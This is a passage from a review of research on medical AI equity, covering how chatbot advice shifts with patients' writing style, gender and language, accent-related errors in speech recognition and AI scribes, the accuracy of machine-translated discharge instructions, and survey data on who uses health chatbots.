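
Gourabathina and colleagues put the overall shift in this advice at about 7 to 9 percent, and the increase was statistically significant for all nine changes. Advice on whether to see a clinician shifted less, by 2.8 points on average.

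The direction of the shifts was less consistent. Lowercase messages mostly moved the advice toward less care. With typos, however, shifts of all kinds rose by 7.0 points and shifts toward less care by only 1.0, so most of the extra shifts must have been toward more care. The same is true of the uncertain tone. The models' overall accuracy did not change. The researchers read the results as a sign that the models are brittle, and they don't claim that any particular change reliably reduces care. The study doesn't show that people who make typos get less care overall, though an unnecessary appointment for one patient does not help another who is wrongly told she can stay at home.

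The differences between women and men were more consistent. Under most of the changes, the models were more likely to drop the advice to see a clinician when the patient was a woman, and more likely to be wrong when they did. After the researchers added white space, the models made about 7 percent more errors for women than for men. The researchers placed the spaces at random, so women's writing style can't explain this gap. But some of it may come from the cases, because the women and men were different patients with different complaints.

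The researchers also tested 1,333 exam-style cases, some of them as conversations in which GPT-4 played the patient. Diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7 points, whichever of seven changes they made. With the case in its original written form, accuracy fell by 7.7 points when they swapped the patient's gender, 7.0 when they added typos and 8.0 when they used capitals. Such similar drops suggest sensitivity to any edit more than a response to a particular style. Yang and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they paraphrased exam questions.

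All four models are now old. The small Llama model was one of the models tested, and it also rewrote the messages for tone and gender and extracted the advice from every answer. The researchers checked its work by hand, but they plan to repeat the study with changes and labels made by people. Having people make the changes would help most with the typos. The software turned "few" into "feWw" and "something" into "somekthing," which is not how a Spanish speaker writes English. A real message might leave out small words or use the wrong word for a symptom, which could lead to more errors in a model's answer.

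### Whole cases in a patient's voice

Patients also describe their cases differently from textbooks, both in what they mention and in what order. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy took 1,000 cases from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions, and had a Gemini model retell each one in three voices. The clinical voice reads like a doctor's summary. In the socioeconomic voice, the patient talks about money and work. In the cultural voice, the patient talks about family and tradition and uses many bodily metaphors. An automated check confirmed that every version kept the original facts, and three physicians found none missing or altered in the 100 questions they reviewed. Twelve open models answered all 3,000 versions.

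| | Clinical voice | Socioeconomic voice | Cultural voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 63.5% | 54.6% | 53.1% |
| Average length in words | 117 | 261 | 301 |
| Gives the age as a number | 99.9% | 50.7% | 52.1% |
| Adds medically relevant detail (three AI judges) | 23–61% | 86–94% | 79–91% |
| Randomness setting (temperature) of the writing model | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

All twelve models were less accurate with both patient voices. Accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.2 to 11.0). The error rate rose from 36.5 to 46.2 percent, a 26 percent increase in wrong answers. Larger models were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell by about as much. However, the largest had 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards.

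One case is a 53-year-old shopkeeper who has become irritable and forgetful over eight months, struggles to find words and has accused a customer of witchcraft. He has frontotemporal dementia, which the exam calls Pick's disease. In the clinical version, he denies hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models chose the right answer. In the cultural version, he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Only 2 of the 11 got it right, and 8 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations.

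Singh and colleagues conclude that the models read the metaphor as a symptom, but something else in the patient's account probably misled them. In the socioeconomic version, the man says he "ain't seeing things," with no phantoms or spirits, and the models gave exactly the same mix of answers. That version also ended with the complete original case.

As the table shows, the versions differ in much more than voice. The researchers checked several of these differences:

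- The penalty was about the same for the shorter and longer halves of the retellings, and for cases with little added detail.
- It was 8.5 points where both patient versions gave the age as a number.
- It was 6.5 points in the 106 questions that had an explicit age and at most one relevant addition per version.
- It was 6.8 points in 84 questions where the writing model had, by accident, pasted the full original case at the end of the socioeconomic version.

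These checks make it unlikely that missing facts or added details explain the whole penalty. The check on length is weaker, because even the shorter patient accounts were presumably much longer than the clinical ones. None of the checks separates the effect of voice from that of the temperature setting, because both patient voices were generated at the high setting and the clinical voice at the low one. The clinical versions are also in the third person and the patient versions in the first. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that voice alone causes the penalty. When they had each model restate the patient's account as a clinical summary before answering, the penalty roughly halved, which suggests that the models often had the necessary knowledge.

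The voices are also artificial. In the cultural version, the shopkeeper complains that words "hide from my tongue like shy birds in a thicket," and few people talk to a doctor like that. The physicians rated the cultural voice the least realistic of the three, and nobody from the communities concerned reviewed it. A better test would be to record real patients describing their illness, then compare the models' answers to the patients' own words with their answers to a doctor's summary of the same visit.

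### Tests on newer models

*Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri, 2026) included two much stronger models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers added a cultural detail, a stated identity, or both to 150 MedQA questions. One cultural detail, for example, was that the symptoms began during evening prayer at a mosque. A clinician confirmed that the right answer stayed the same. As a control, the researchers added a neutral sentence about the patient showing ID at registration.

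The cultural detail alone made almost no difference. GPT-5.2 answered 92.7 percent of the original questions correctly, and about 91 percent with either a cultural detail or the neutral sentence added. With both the detail and the identity, its accuracy fell to 86.4 percent, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 92.7 to 86.9 percent. A six-point drop is nine questions out of 150, so its exact size is uncertain. GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped by only 2.7 points when it had to write a short explanation before answering.

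This result is more encouraging than the retelling study's, but adding one sentence to an otherwise clinical text is a much smaller change than using a 300-word personal account.

Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, found a larger effect in Gemini 3.5 Flash by changing the language of the message. For a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea, the model recommended the emergency room in 30 percent of runs in English and Arabic and in none in Japanese or Hindi, although it rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language. Translating the Japanese message back into English raised the rate to about the English level, so a bad translation wasn't the cause.

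The model seems to have inferred where the patient lived from the language of the message. When Wong added a sentence placing the patient in the United States, emergency room recommendations rose by up to 76.7 percentage points for the other languages. An English message from Tokyo got the recommendation in only 6.7 percent of runs. Adjusting for location could be sensible, since health systems differ, but a Japanese speaker in Chicago would get advice for the wrong country. The study tested one set of symptoms, with 30 runs per condition.

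Results may also depend on how researchers signal a group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used dialect as one cue for race. The researchers had a model translate health questions into African American English, which produced sentences like "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days," and then reviewed and corrected the translations. Different cues led to different conclusions about bias, so a null result with names or labels, like the one in the pain audit, doesn't rule out an effect of dialect.

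None of these experiments followed real patients. They show that style can change an answer, but not how often the change would harm someone's health.

### Speech recognition

When patients speak instead of writing, software has to transcribe their speech before a language model can use it. This matters most for AI scribes, the note-taking tools that most US hospitals now use. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes how a speech recognition system transcribes the conversation and labels the speakers, and a language model then turns the transcript into a note. Errors in the transcript compound when the model writes the note.

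Researchers usually measure these errors with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

If a patient says "I have no chest pain," the word error rate is 20 percent whether the transcript leaves out "no" or changes "pain" to "pains." The measure can show that a system makes more mistakes with one group, but not whether those mistakes are dangerous.

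Racial gaps in accuracy are well documented in older speech recognition systems. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which five commercial systems had an average word error rate of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for White speakers. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* reports that, in recordings of home care patients, one of Amazon's systems had a median word error rate of 50 percent for Black patients and 33 percent for White patients.

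*The Multicultural Medical Assistant*, by Adedeji, Sanni and colleagues (2025), compared accents from three countries. They ran six speech recognition systems on 191 simulated consultations and also calculated an error rate for medical terms alone.

| Recordings | Word error rate | Error rate for medical terms | Word error rate of Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 17.2% | 23.8% | 10.2% |
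| United Kingdom | 13.4% | 10.1% | 9.3% |
| United States | 8.7% | 4.5% | 6.2% |

The gap is widest for medical terms, where errors matter most. In one of the study's examples, a system transcribed "Dioralyte," a rehydration powder, as "diuretics," drugs that make the body lose water. But the recordings come from three separate collections, so differences in sound quality or in the illnesses discussed may account for some of the gap. The gap also depends heavily on the system. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, it was 4 points between the Nigerian and US recordings, less than half the average.

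A language model can sometimes correct transcription errors. *Accents Still Confuse AI* reports that OpenAI's Whisper made significantly more errors when non-native speakers read clinical texts, and that correction by GPT-4o recovered the lost accuracy. Adedeji and colleagues found that this kind of correction helped the weaker systems but not the best one, Gemini, whose word error rate on the Nigerian recordings rose from 10.2 to 12.9 percent after correction.

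Most systems also transcribe doctors better than patients. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) used 162 real recordings from a psychiatric and neurological hospital in India, made on mobile phones in busy wards and clinics. Its detailed analysis of speakers covered one Indian system, Sarvam, whose median word error rate was 56.8 percent for patients and 50.5 percent for doctors. Patients gave shorter and more broken answers, and they may have sat farther from the microphone.

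In the same study, error rates were higher for patients without a university degree (43.2 percent) than for graduates (37.6 percent). Language probably explains much of this gap, because most graduates spoke English, which the system handled best, and most Kannada speakers, for whom it did worst, had no degree. Among English speakers, patients without a degree had slightly fewer errors. As in Adedeji's study, the choice of system mattered more than any trait of the speaker. On the English recordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a word error rate of 14 percent, compared with 75 percent for Google's dedicated speech-to-text service.

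### AI scribes

Transcription errors don't always reach the note, because the language model can often infer what the speaker meant. *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* (Draper, Leake and colleagues, 2026) tested one scribe on simulated consultations in England and found that accent had no significant effect on the number of errors, whether the patient or the doctor had the accent. *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test* reports that this part of the study covered 70 consultations, most with synthetic voices that the researchers had chosen to be intelligible. Most errors were omissions. The transcripts contained some worrying mistakes, such as misheard word endings that affected negation, as when "can't" becomes "can."

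The study spread 70 consultations over many accents, so it could have missed a moderate difference. It also used clear synthetic speech, which made the test easy. In interviews for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, several clinicians linked errors in their own AI-drafted notes to accents or unclear audio.

Speech disorders caused much greater problems. Draper's team played the scribe public recordings of people with five kinds of disorder. The scribe recognized nearly every word from speakers with a cleft palate, but its accuracy fell sharply for those with a phonological impairment, who replace or drop certain sounds in a regular pattern. These recordings were not medical conversations, so the test assessed only the transcripts. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, argue that the risks of AI scribes fall disproportionately on patients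 with speech disorders or psychiatric illness, and they call for audits that measure more than word error rates.

Evidence from real consultations is mixed. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found no differences by patients' age, background or education, but the summaries were worse when patients switched languages during the visit. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that scribes also carried interpreters' mistakes into the note in simulated visits.

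An accurate note can still leave out what a patient cared about. A review described in the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* found that AI summaries tend to favor clinical information over the patient's own story. It also found that patients may withhold information about drug use or domestic abuse when they know AI is processing the recording. Patients who explain their illness in terms of their circumstances may lose the most, though this is a guess.

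*Beyond Time Saved* notes that most published evaluations cover English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. It also points out that human-written notes are an unequal baseline, because they describe minority patients in stigmatizing terms more often.

Reddy and colleagues compared the quality of AI and human notes for the US Veterans Health Administration. According to HealthDay's *ACP* (2026), they had 11 AI scribes and 18 people write notes on five standardized primary care cases, and 30 raters scored the notes. The AI notes scored lower on all five cases. TechTarget reports that the scribes were also less consistent than the human note takers in scenarios with non-native English speakers, background noise or face masks. This is some evidence that AI scribes could widen a gap between native and non-native English speakers, but the study had only five cases and also included noise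 and masks, so we can't tell from it how much of the problem comes from accent.

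## Does machine translation help or harm patients who use another language?

Many patients with limited English proficiency leave the hospital with instructions they can't read. *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions* (Austad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 discharges from a safety-net hospital in New England between 2017 and 2022. Of the 100 patients who preferred a language other than English, only 8 got instructions in that language. The researchers chose equal numbers from each language group, so 8 percent isn't the hospital's overall rate. Four of the 20 Spanish speakers got instructions in Spanish. None of the 20 patients who spoke less common languages, such as Somali and Arabic, got instructions in their own language.

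*Unveiling the gaps* reports a better rate in emergency care, where 55 percent of patients who preferred a language other than English got instructions in that language. But translation can't add warnings that the clinician left out. Only 61 percent of these patients' instructions included return precautions, the warning signs that should bring a patient back, compared with 91 percent for English speakers.

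Delay is a large part of the problem. A professional written translation commonly takes several days, and 90 to 120 minutes at best, according to Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*. Most US hospitals can get an interpreter on the phone, but *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* explains that emergency staff often have no way to request an urgent written translation. Many hospitals have ready-made sheets in several languages for common diagnoses, but these lack details specific to each patient, such as which clinic to visit and when. Without a written translation of those details, the best option is to write the instructions in English and have an interpreter read them aloud. Many clinicians use Google Translate instead because it is quicker.

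Most studies compare machine translation with professional translation, which is the alternative these patients are least likely to get.

### Why quality depends on the language

A model needs many examples of a language to learn its vocabulary and grammar, and medical terms are rare even in large collections of text. *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice* (Han, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a public training collection of 46 languages in which English, Chinese, French and Spanish make up about 70 percent of the text.

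They also tested whether good translation can make up for scarce training text. They took 442 medical exam questions in English and Chinese, had GPT-4o translate them into four other languages, and gave all the versions to four models.

| Language | Training text, as a share of the amount in English | Fall in exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 15.4% | 10.3% |
| Hindi | 5.1% | 4.6% |
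| Bengali | 3.8% | 7.2% |

The amount of text explains only part of this pattern. Arabic has almost as much text as Portuguese, but the models did far worse in it. Han and colleagues point out that Portuguese resembles Spanish and French, so a model can apply much of what it learned from those languages to Portuguese. Arabic has no such relative among the languages with the most text.

These results also matter for patients who ask a chatbot health questions in a language other than English, because its answers may be less accurate. But some of the loss in accuracy probably comes from errors in GPT-4o's translations, and patients' questions differ from exam questions. In Wong's headache experiment, the advice also changed with the language.

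### Tests on discharge instructions

The most detailed comparison comes from Seattle Children's Hospital. Martos and colleagues took 34 instructions the hospital had given families, divided them into 148 sections, and had both professionals and a machine translate them into four languages. Other professional translators then graded each section without knowing its source. An error counted as clinically important if it could harm the patient, impair care or delay it.

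| Language | Sections with a clinically important error: machine | Professional | Whole instructions with at least one: machine | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

One translation turned a feeding tube into a "test tube," and another changed a warning about changes in sensation after surgery to "changes in poetry." A third left out the instruction for a child with worsening symptoms to take rescue medication.

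More than half of the professionally translated Chinese instructions had at least one clinically important error, so either the graders were strict or professional translation is less reliable than people assume. Because each language had its own graders, comparisons between machine and professional translation within a language are more reliable than comparisons between languages.

The study used Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a neural machine translation system built only to translate, rather than a language model. The hospital's language staff had preferred it to a language model in a trial with two instructions per language, and the hospital's informatics leaders worried that a language model would invent content. The team tried to improve the system with the hospital's own translated documents, but this helped only in Vietnamese. The vendor didn't offer this customization for Somali,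 where the system most needed improvement.

Early results for language models also differed by language. In a 2024 study of children's discharge instructions, ChatGPT and Google Translate did about as well as professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that in Haitian Creole, 33.3 percent of ChatGPT's translations had potentially significant errors, compared with 23.3 percent for Google Translate and 8.3 percent for professional translators.

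Several larger or newer studies followed. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation of patient-specific discharge instructions*, checked emergency department discharge instructions sentence by sentence. Carreras Tartak (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions by a Large Language Model*, reports a test in which two physicians and two interpreters graded Claude's Spanish. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) used text that still contained the clinicians' spelling and grammar mistakes, which made the test more realistic. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, included Albanian, which researchers had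 apparently never tested for this purpose.

| Study | Tools | Instructions | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, Google Translate | Emergency instructions in Spanish, Chinese and Russian | At least 90% of sentences accurate in Spanish and Chinese, fewer in Russian; potential harm in at most 6% of instructions |
| Carreras Tartak | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 real ones in Spanish | Average scores of 4.8 to 5.0 out of 5; one translation flagged, then accepted |
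| *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* | GPT-4o, Google Translate | 53 real ones in Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese | Not inferior to professionals in meaning, completeness or severity of errors; less fluent in Spanish and Portuguese |
| Wu and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, Copilot, Google Translate | 4 written for the study, in Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese | No harmful errors from ChatGPT-4; potential harm in 2 of 4 Albanian instructions from each of the other tools |

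Spanish does well in every study. In Claude's test, a grader flagged only one translation, which used *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion," a correct term that only some Spanish speakers use. That study had no professional translations for comparison, so we can't tell how generous its graders were. In Seattle, professional Spanish translations averaged only 4.2 for fluency, and Claude is unlikely to have been that much better than the professionals.

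The Albanian result is weak evidence. Even if ChatGPT-4 made a harmful error in half of all Albanian instructions, a sample of four would contain no harmful errors about 6 percent of the time. A single translator also graded all the Albanian texts.

Sentence-level accuracy can overstate how often a whole instruction is correct. If a model translates 90 percent of sentences correctly and its errors are independent, a ten-sentence instruction has only a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of being entirely correct. Most of those errors must be minor, since Kong and colleagues found potential harm in no more than 6 percent of instructions. For Russian, *Beyond translation* reports sentence accuracy of about 89 percent for ChatGPT-4 and 80 percent for Google Translate.

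The studies' results differ most for Chinese. The Seattle system did much worse than professionals, while the 2026 comparison found GPT-4o and Google Translate "non-inferior" in all four areas graded. In a noninferiority test, researchers set in advance the largest shortfall they will accept, and the machine passes only if the whole confidence interval stays below that margin. The Seattle team accepted a shortfall of less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the 2026 team accepted 0.5. The choice matters for close results such as Seattle's machine translations into Spanish, which scored 0.08 points lower than professional ones on meaning. The interval reached 0.20, so they narrowly failed a test they would have passed easily under the looser margin.

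The margin can't explain the disagreement about Chinese, because the Seattle system fell short on meaning by 0.95 points. A better model may partly explain it, but another study, described below, rated GPT-4o's Chinese below professional work. The human benchmark may also have been lower in 2026, because it came from medical interpreters, who specialize in speech, and Wu and colleagues stress that written translation is a separate skill.

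The language models in these tests all came out in 2024 or earlier. Newer models may have closed some of the gaps, but a hospital would need to test them in Somali or Armenian before relying on them.

### Correction by a human translator

A human translator can correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 20 passages from instructions that doctors at a children's hospital had written. The study compared GPT-4o's translations, the same translations after a professional linguist corrected them, and translations that other linguists made from scratch. A total of 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations without knowing how each was made.

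| Language | Ratings for AI alone, compared with professional | Overall quality after correction, compared with professional | Minutes to correct | Minutes to translate from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Similar | Higher | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| Bengali | Similar | Higher | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Arabic | Mostly lower | Similar | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Simplified Chinese | Mostly lower | Similar | 7.4 | 18.8 |
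| Somali | Much lower | Similar | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Armenian | Much lower | Higher | 11.2 | 13.0 |

Correcting a GPT-4o draft took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch. Raters preferred the corrected version 46.5 percent of the time and the professional translation 28.4 percent. In Armenian, the overall quality score rose from 2.4 out of 5 for GPT-4o alone to 3.9 after correction, compared with 3.6 for the professional translation. But the Armenian drafts needed so much work that correcting them saved hardly any time. The Bengali translations were better than the language's small share of training text would suggest, which is another reason to test each language.

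The Somali result is somewhat suspect. GPT-4o's Somali was among its worst, yet correcting it took less than half as long as correcting its Spanish, which was already good. Linguists still rated the corrected Somali less complete and less fluent than the professional version. The corrector may have been fast, or may have accepted too much of the draft, a known risk when people check a machine's work.

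Correcting AI drafts also seems unlikely to end the long waits on its own. A professional takes about 17 minutes to translate 75 words, so most of a delay of several days must come from ordering, queues and handovers, which the study's times exclude. A hospital that sends AI drafts to the same outside agency would save ten minutes of work but might still get the translation after the patient has gone home.

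Whoever corrects an AI draft also has to know the language it is written in. A doctor who reads English but not Somali can catch a wrong dose in an English draft, but not in a Somali one.

### Why automatic scores miss dangerous errors

Human grading is slow, so developers often use software to score translations. Older methods, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count how many words and phrases a translation shares with a professional's reference translation. To see the problem in a simplified English example, suppose the reference is "Take one tablet every morning with food."

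| Translation | Words that match the reference | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| "Take one tablet every morning without food" | 6 of 7 (86%) | No |
| "Each morning, have one pill with a meal" | 3 of 8 (38%) | Yes |

The dangerous version scores more than twice as high as the safe one. The word error rate for speech recognition has the same flaw.

Newer methods turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how close the two lists are. They can correctly rate "pill" and "tablet" as nearly the same in meaning, but they can also rate "daily" and "twice daily" that way because the two phrases appear in similar contexts.

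Researchers at the University of Colorado compared both kinds of score with clinicians' reviews of Spanish discharge instructions. *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Lammert, 2026) reports that the automatic scores were often high where clinicians found problems with accuracy. The scores frequently failed to detect wrong medication instructions, missing return precautions, and errors in negation or urgency. The researchers would still use automatic scores to choose between models, but not to decide whether a translation is safe for patients.

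Human graders aren't fully consistent either, and Brewster's raters agreed only moderately in five of the six languages. Clinicians, linguists and families may also want different things from a translation, so it makes sense to ask all three.

### Live interpretation

Speech is harder to translate than writing because people hesitate, restart sentences and leave things unsaid. In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) compared the app with trained interpreters on 14 passages of doctors' speech from real clinic visits, with every "um" left in. A researcher read each passage into the app's voice mode, while the interpreters translated the original recordings. Other translators then translated the results back into English without seeing the original, and a clinician judged which differences mattered medically.

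The app made clinically important errors in 33.3 percent of passages and the interpreters in 4.8 percent. In one case, advice to do something "every morning even if you don't have a headache" came back as "if you don't have a headache every morning." Of 14 passages, the app got 2 wrong in Spanish, 2 in Vietnamese, 7 in Swahili and 8 in Burmese.

Interpreters weren't always much better than the app. The Amharic interpreter made important errors in 3 of the 14 passages, compared with 4 for the app. The study used only one interpreter per language, so this result may reflect the interpreter more than the language. Translating everything back into English also adds errors that the study can't separate from the original ones, but a gap of 33 to 5 is still too large to dismiss.

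LingualAI, an app built for clinics, did better in Spanish. Researchers at UTHealth Houston tested the app, which is their own, on scripted ear, nose and throat consultations. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was not inferior to certified interpreters in medical terminology or meaning. It was less clear and much less fluent, scoring 3.72 out of 5 for fluency compared with the interpreters' 4.86. Bilingual clinicians also had less confidence in using its translations for care. The scripts avoided the interruptions and background noise of a real clinic, so the app could perform worse there.

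*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, which covers heart and lung consultations, reports promising results but advises against replacing interpreters. Monash Health in Australia is trying out a live translation tool in its hospitals and clinics, starting with 10 languages. At home, 45 percent of its patients speak a language other than English (Lagonsin, 2026, *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*).

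Errors in live speech are also harder to notice because the words are gone once the conversation moves on, whereas patients can show a written sheet to a relative. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on voice translation in which health professionals thought they had achieved their goal in over 80 percent of consultations, but were satisfied with the communication in only 54 percent. *Beyond translation* adds that even imperfect AI interpretation often reassures patients, so their reassurance doesn't show that it was accurate.

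### Is an imperfect translation better than none?

Elaine Khoong, a physician who studied Google Translate's translations of discharge instructions in 2019, argued that patients would be worse off with no written translation. Kurtzman, writing for the University of California, recounts her example of a patient with a neck injury who went home with a cervical collar but didn't understand that they needed to wear it. The patient later came back holding the collar and the English instructions, and asked what the instructions said.

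A rough translation would probably have helped this patient. But the patient knew they couldn't read the English sheet, so they asked for help. If they had received a fluent translation with the mistaken instruction to wear the collar only at night, they would have had no reason to ask.

A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the language. Let *B* be the benefit of a correct translation over an English sheet, *H* the harm from a translation with a serious error, and *e* the share of translations that have one. Machine translation helps on average if

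(1 − *e*) × *B* > *e* × *H*, or equivalently *H* ÷ *B* < (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

In Seattle, 8 of the 34 machine-translated Spanish instruction sheets had a clinically important error, so the ratio of correct to faulty sheets was 26 ÷ 8, or 3.25. Patients would be better off with English only if a faulty sheet did more than 3.25 times as much harm as a correct one did good. For Somali, the ratio was 1 ÷ 33, so machine translation would be worse than English unless its errors were almost harmless. This calculation understates the value of machine translation, because a sheet with one bad section can still be useful. But accounting for that is unlikely to change the result for Somali, because 92 percent of the Somali sections were wrong.

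The calculation also assumes that the patient would otherwise get only an English sheet. If an interpreter would have read the instructions aloud, machine translation may be no better, even in Spanish, when the message is complicated. Khoong's team suggested that clinicians go through the instructions aloud while patients follow the machine translation, so that patients can point out confusing passages. They also recommended giving patients the English version, so that relatives who read English can compare the two.

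The risk of machine translation also depends on the document. Brewster and colleagues would consider fully automatic translation for low-risk tasks such as scheduling appointments, but only in languages where the tool has passed strict tests. Instructions about medication changes or when to return for care are riskier to translate because one wrong word can reverse their meaning. US rules already require a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical text.

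Hospitals may need less instant translation than they think. Of the 34 instructions in the Seattle study, 27 consisted entirely of standard templates, even though the researchers had skipped repeated ones. A hospital could pay professionals to translate each template once and reuse it for years. It would then need machine translation, with human correction, only for the text clinicians write for a specific patient.

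Machine translation creates a lower standard of care when it replaces help that patients would otherwise have had. If a clinic stops calling interpreters for its Burmese speakers and uses an app instead, those patients get a translation that nobody at the clinic can check, while English speakers still get their instructions from a doctor. The clinic may still appear to have improved language access, because every patient now gets something in their own language.

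## Who gets access to these tools, and can they narrow gaps in care?

Whether a machine translation or a chatbot's medical advice helps a patient depends on what the patient would have had without it. People have two opposite worries about who gets these tools.

One worry is that the benefits will go to patients and hospitals that are already well off. This assumes that the tools help their users, and that people with more money and schooling use them more or use them better. In KFF's 2026 podcast episode *AI in Health Care*, the emergency physician Uché Blackstock argues that communities should shape how AI is governed, along with regulators and review boards.

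The other worry is that poorer patients will get a chatbot instead of a clinician. It assumes that the chatbot is worse and that these patients would otherwise have seen a clinician.

Both worries could come true, even though one treats the tool as a benefit and the other as a poor substitute. Well-off patients might use chatbots to get more out of their doctors, while other patients use them because they have no doctor.

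### Who asks chatbots about their health

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults whether they ever use chatbots for any of eight health reasons, such as working out the cause of a symptom. Yam reports that 34 percent said they do.

| Group | Share who use chatbots for health |
|---|---|
| Upper income | 48% |
| Middle income | 33% |
| Lower income | 28% |
| Four-year college degree | 44% |
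| High school or less | 23% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 56% |
| Hispanic | 39% |
| Black | 35% |
| White | 29% |
| Ages 18–29 | 44% |
| Ages 65 and over | 17% |

The gaps by income and education fit the first worry, but the racial pattern doesn't, because White adults use chatbots least. Use also differs greatly by age, and older adults, who need the most medical care, are the least likely to ask a chatbot about it.

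In its May 2026 poll, KFF found a much smaller income gap. About three in ten adults at every level of income and education used AI for health information at least monthly, although KFF reports in its summary that use is more common among people with higher incomes or more education. Pew counted anyone who ever uses a chatbot for health, while KFF counted regular users. Richer people may therefore be more likely to have tried a chatbot without being much more likely to use one regularly.

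Uninsured adults are somewhat more likely than insured adults to use AI for health advice. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* cites an earlier KFF poll, from February and March 2026, in which 40 percent of uninsured adults had done so in the past year, compared with 31 percent of insured adults. The difference comes from mental health. KFF found that 30 percent of uninsured adults had asked AI about their mental health, compared with 14 percent of insured adults. Black adults (21 percent) and Hispanic adults (19 percent) were also more likely than White adults (12 percent) to have asked about it. Use for physical health didn't differ by race or insurance. Uninsured people also tend to be young, so age may explain some of the pattern.

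None of these polls reports separate results for rural adults. A long drive to the nearest clinic is a good reason to ask a chatbot, but a poor internet connection makes that harder, so it isn't obvious whether rural adults would use chatbots more or less than other adults.

### Patient portals and hospital budgets

Hospitals' AI-drafted messages reach patients mainly through the patient portal, so a drafting tool won't speed up replies to patients who have no portal account or who always phone. They could even wait longer if the clinic moves staff from the phones to the inbox, though this is a guess.

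Drafts could also narrow a gap. If the slow replies in Boston are partly due to short-staffed clinics, a tool that saved staff time would help those clinics most. This is mostly hypothetical so far, because clinicians in the live pilots seldom used the drafts.

Whether these tools narrow gaps in care also depends on which clinics and hospitals get them. Safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor or uninsured patients, have less money for software and for staff to test it. The drafting tool usually comes from the records vendor, so a poor hospital doesn't have to build anything if its vendor offers the tool, but it may have to wait if its vendor doesn't. The national adoption figures for 2025 are averages over all hospitals, so they can't show whether safety-net hospitals are behind.

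### A chatbot in place of a clinician

There is fairly good evidence that some people turn to chatbots because they can't get care. In KFF's February and March poll, 19 percent of people who used AI for health said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and TechTarget reports that it was a minor reason for another 27 percent. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32 percent said cost was a major reason. Among users under 30, 38 percent said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6 percent of users aged 50 and over.

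If low-income adults use AI about as often as everyone else, roughly one in ten of them (32 percent of 32 percent) asked AI about their health in the past year largely because they couldn't afford a provider. That is a substantial number of people, but a minority of users. The most common major reason, which 65 percent gave, was wanting a quick answer.

Many users don't follow up with a provider afterward. KFF found that 58 percent of those who asked about physical health did, compared with 42 percent of those who asked about mental health. These figures are hard to interpret because someone who reads that they can stay home with a cold loses nothing by not seeing a provider.

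The pollsters also didn't ask what people would have done without the chatbot, which matters most for the substitution argument. For many, the alternative may not have been a doctor. In KFF's May poll, 40 percent of adults with incomes of $40,000 or less used social media for health information at least monthly. A quarter of those users said a major reason was having no regular provider or not being able to afford one. A chatbot could easily be better than what they find on social media.

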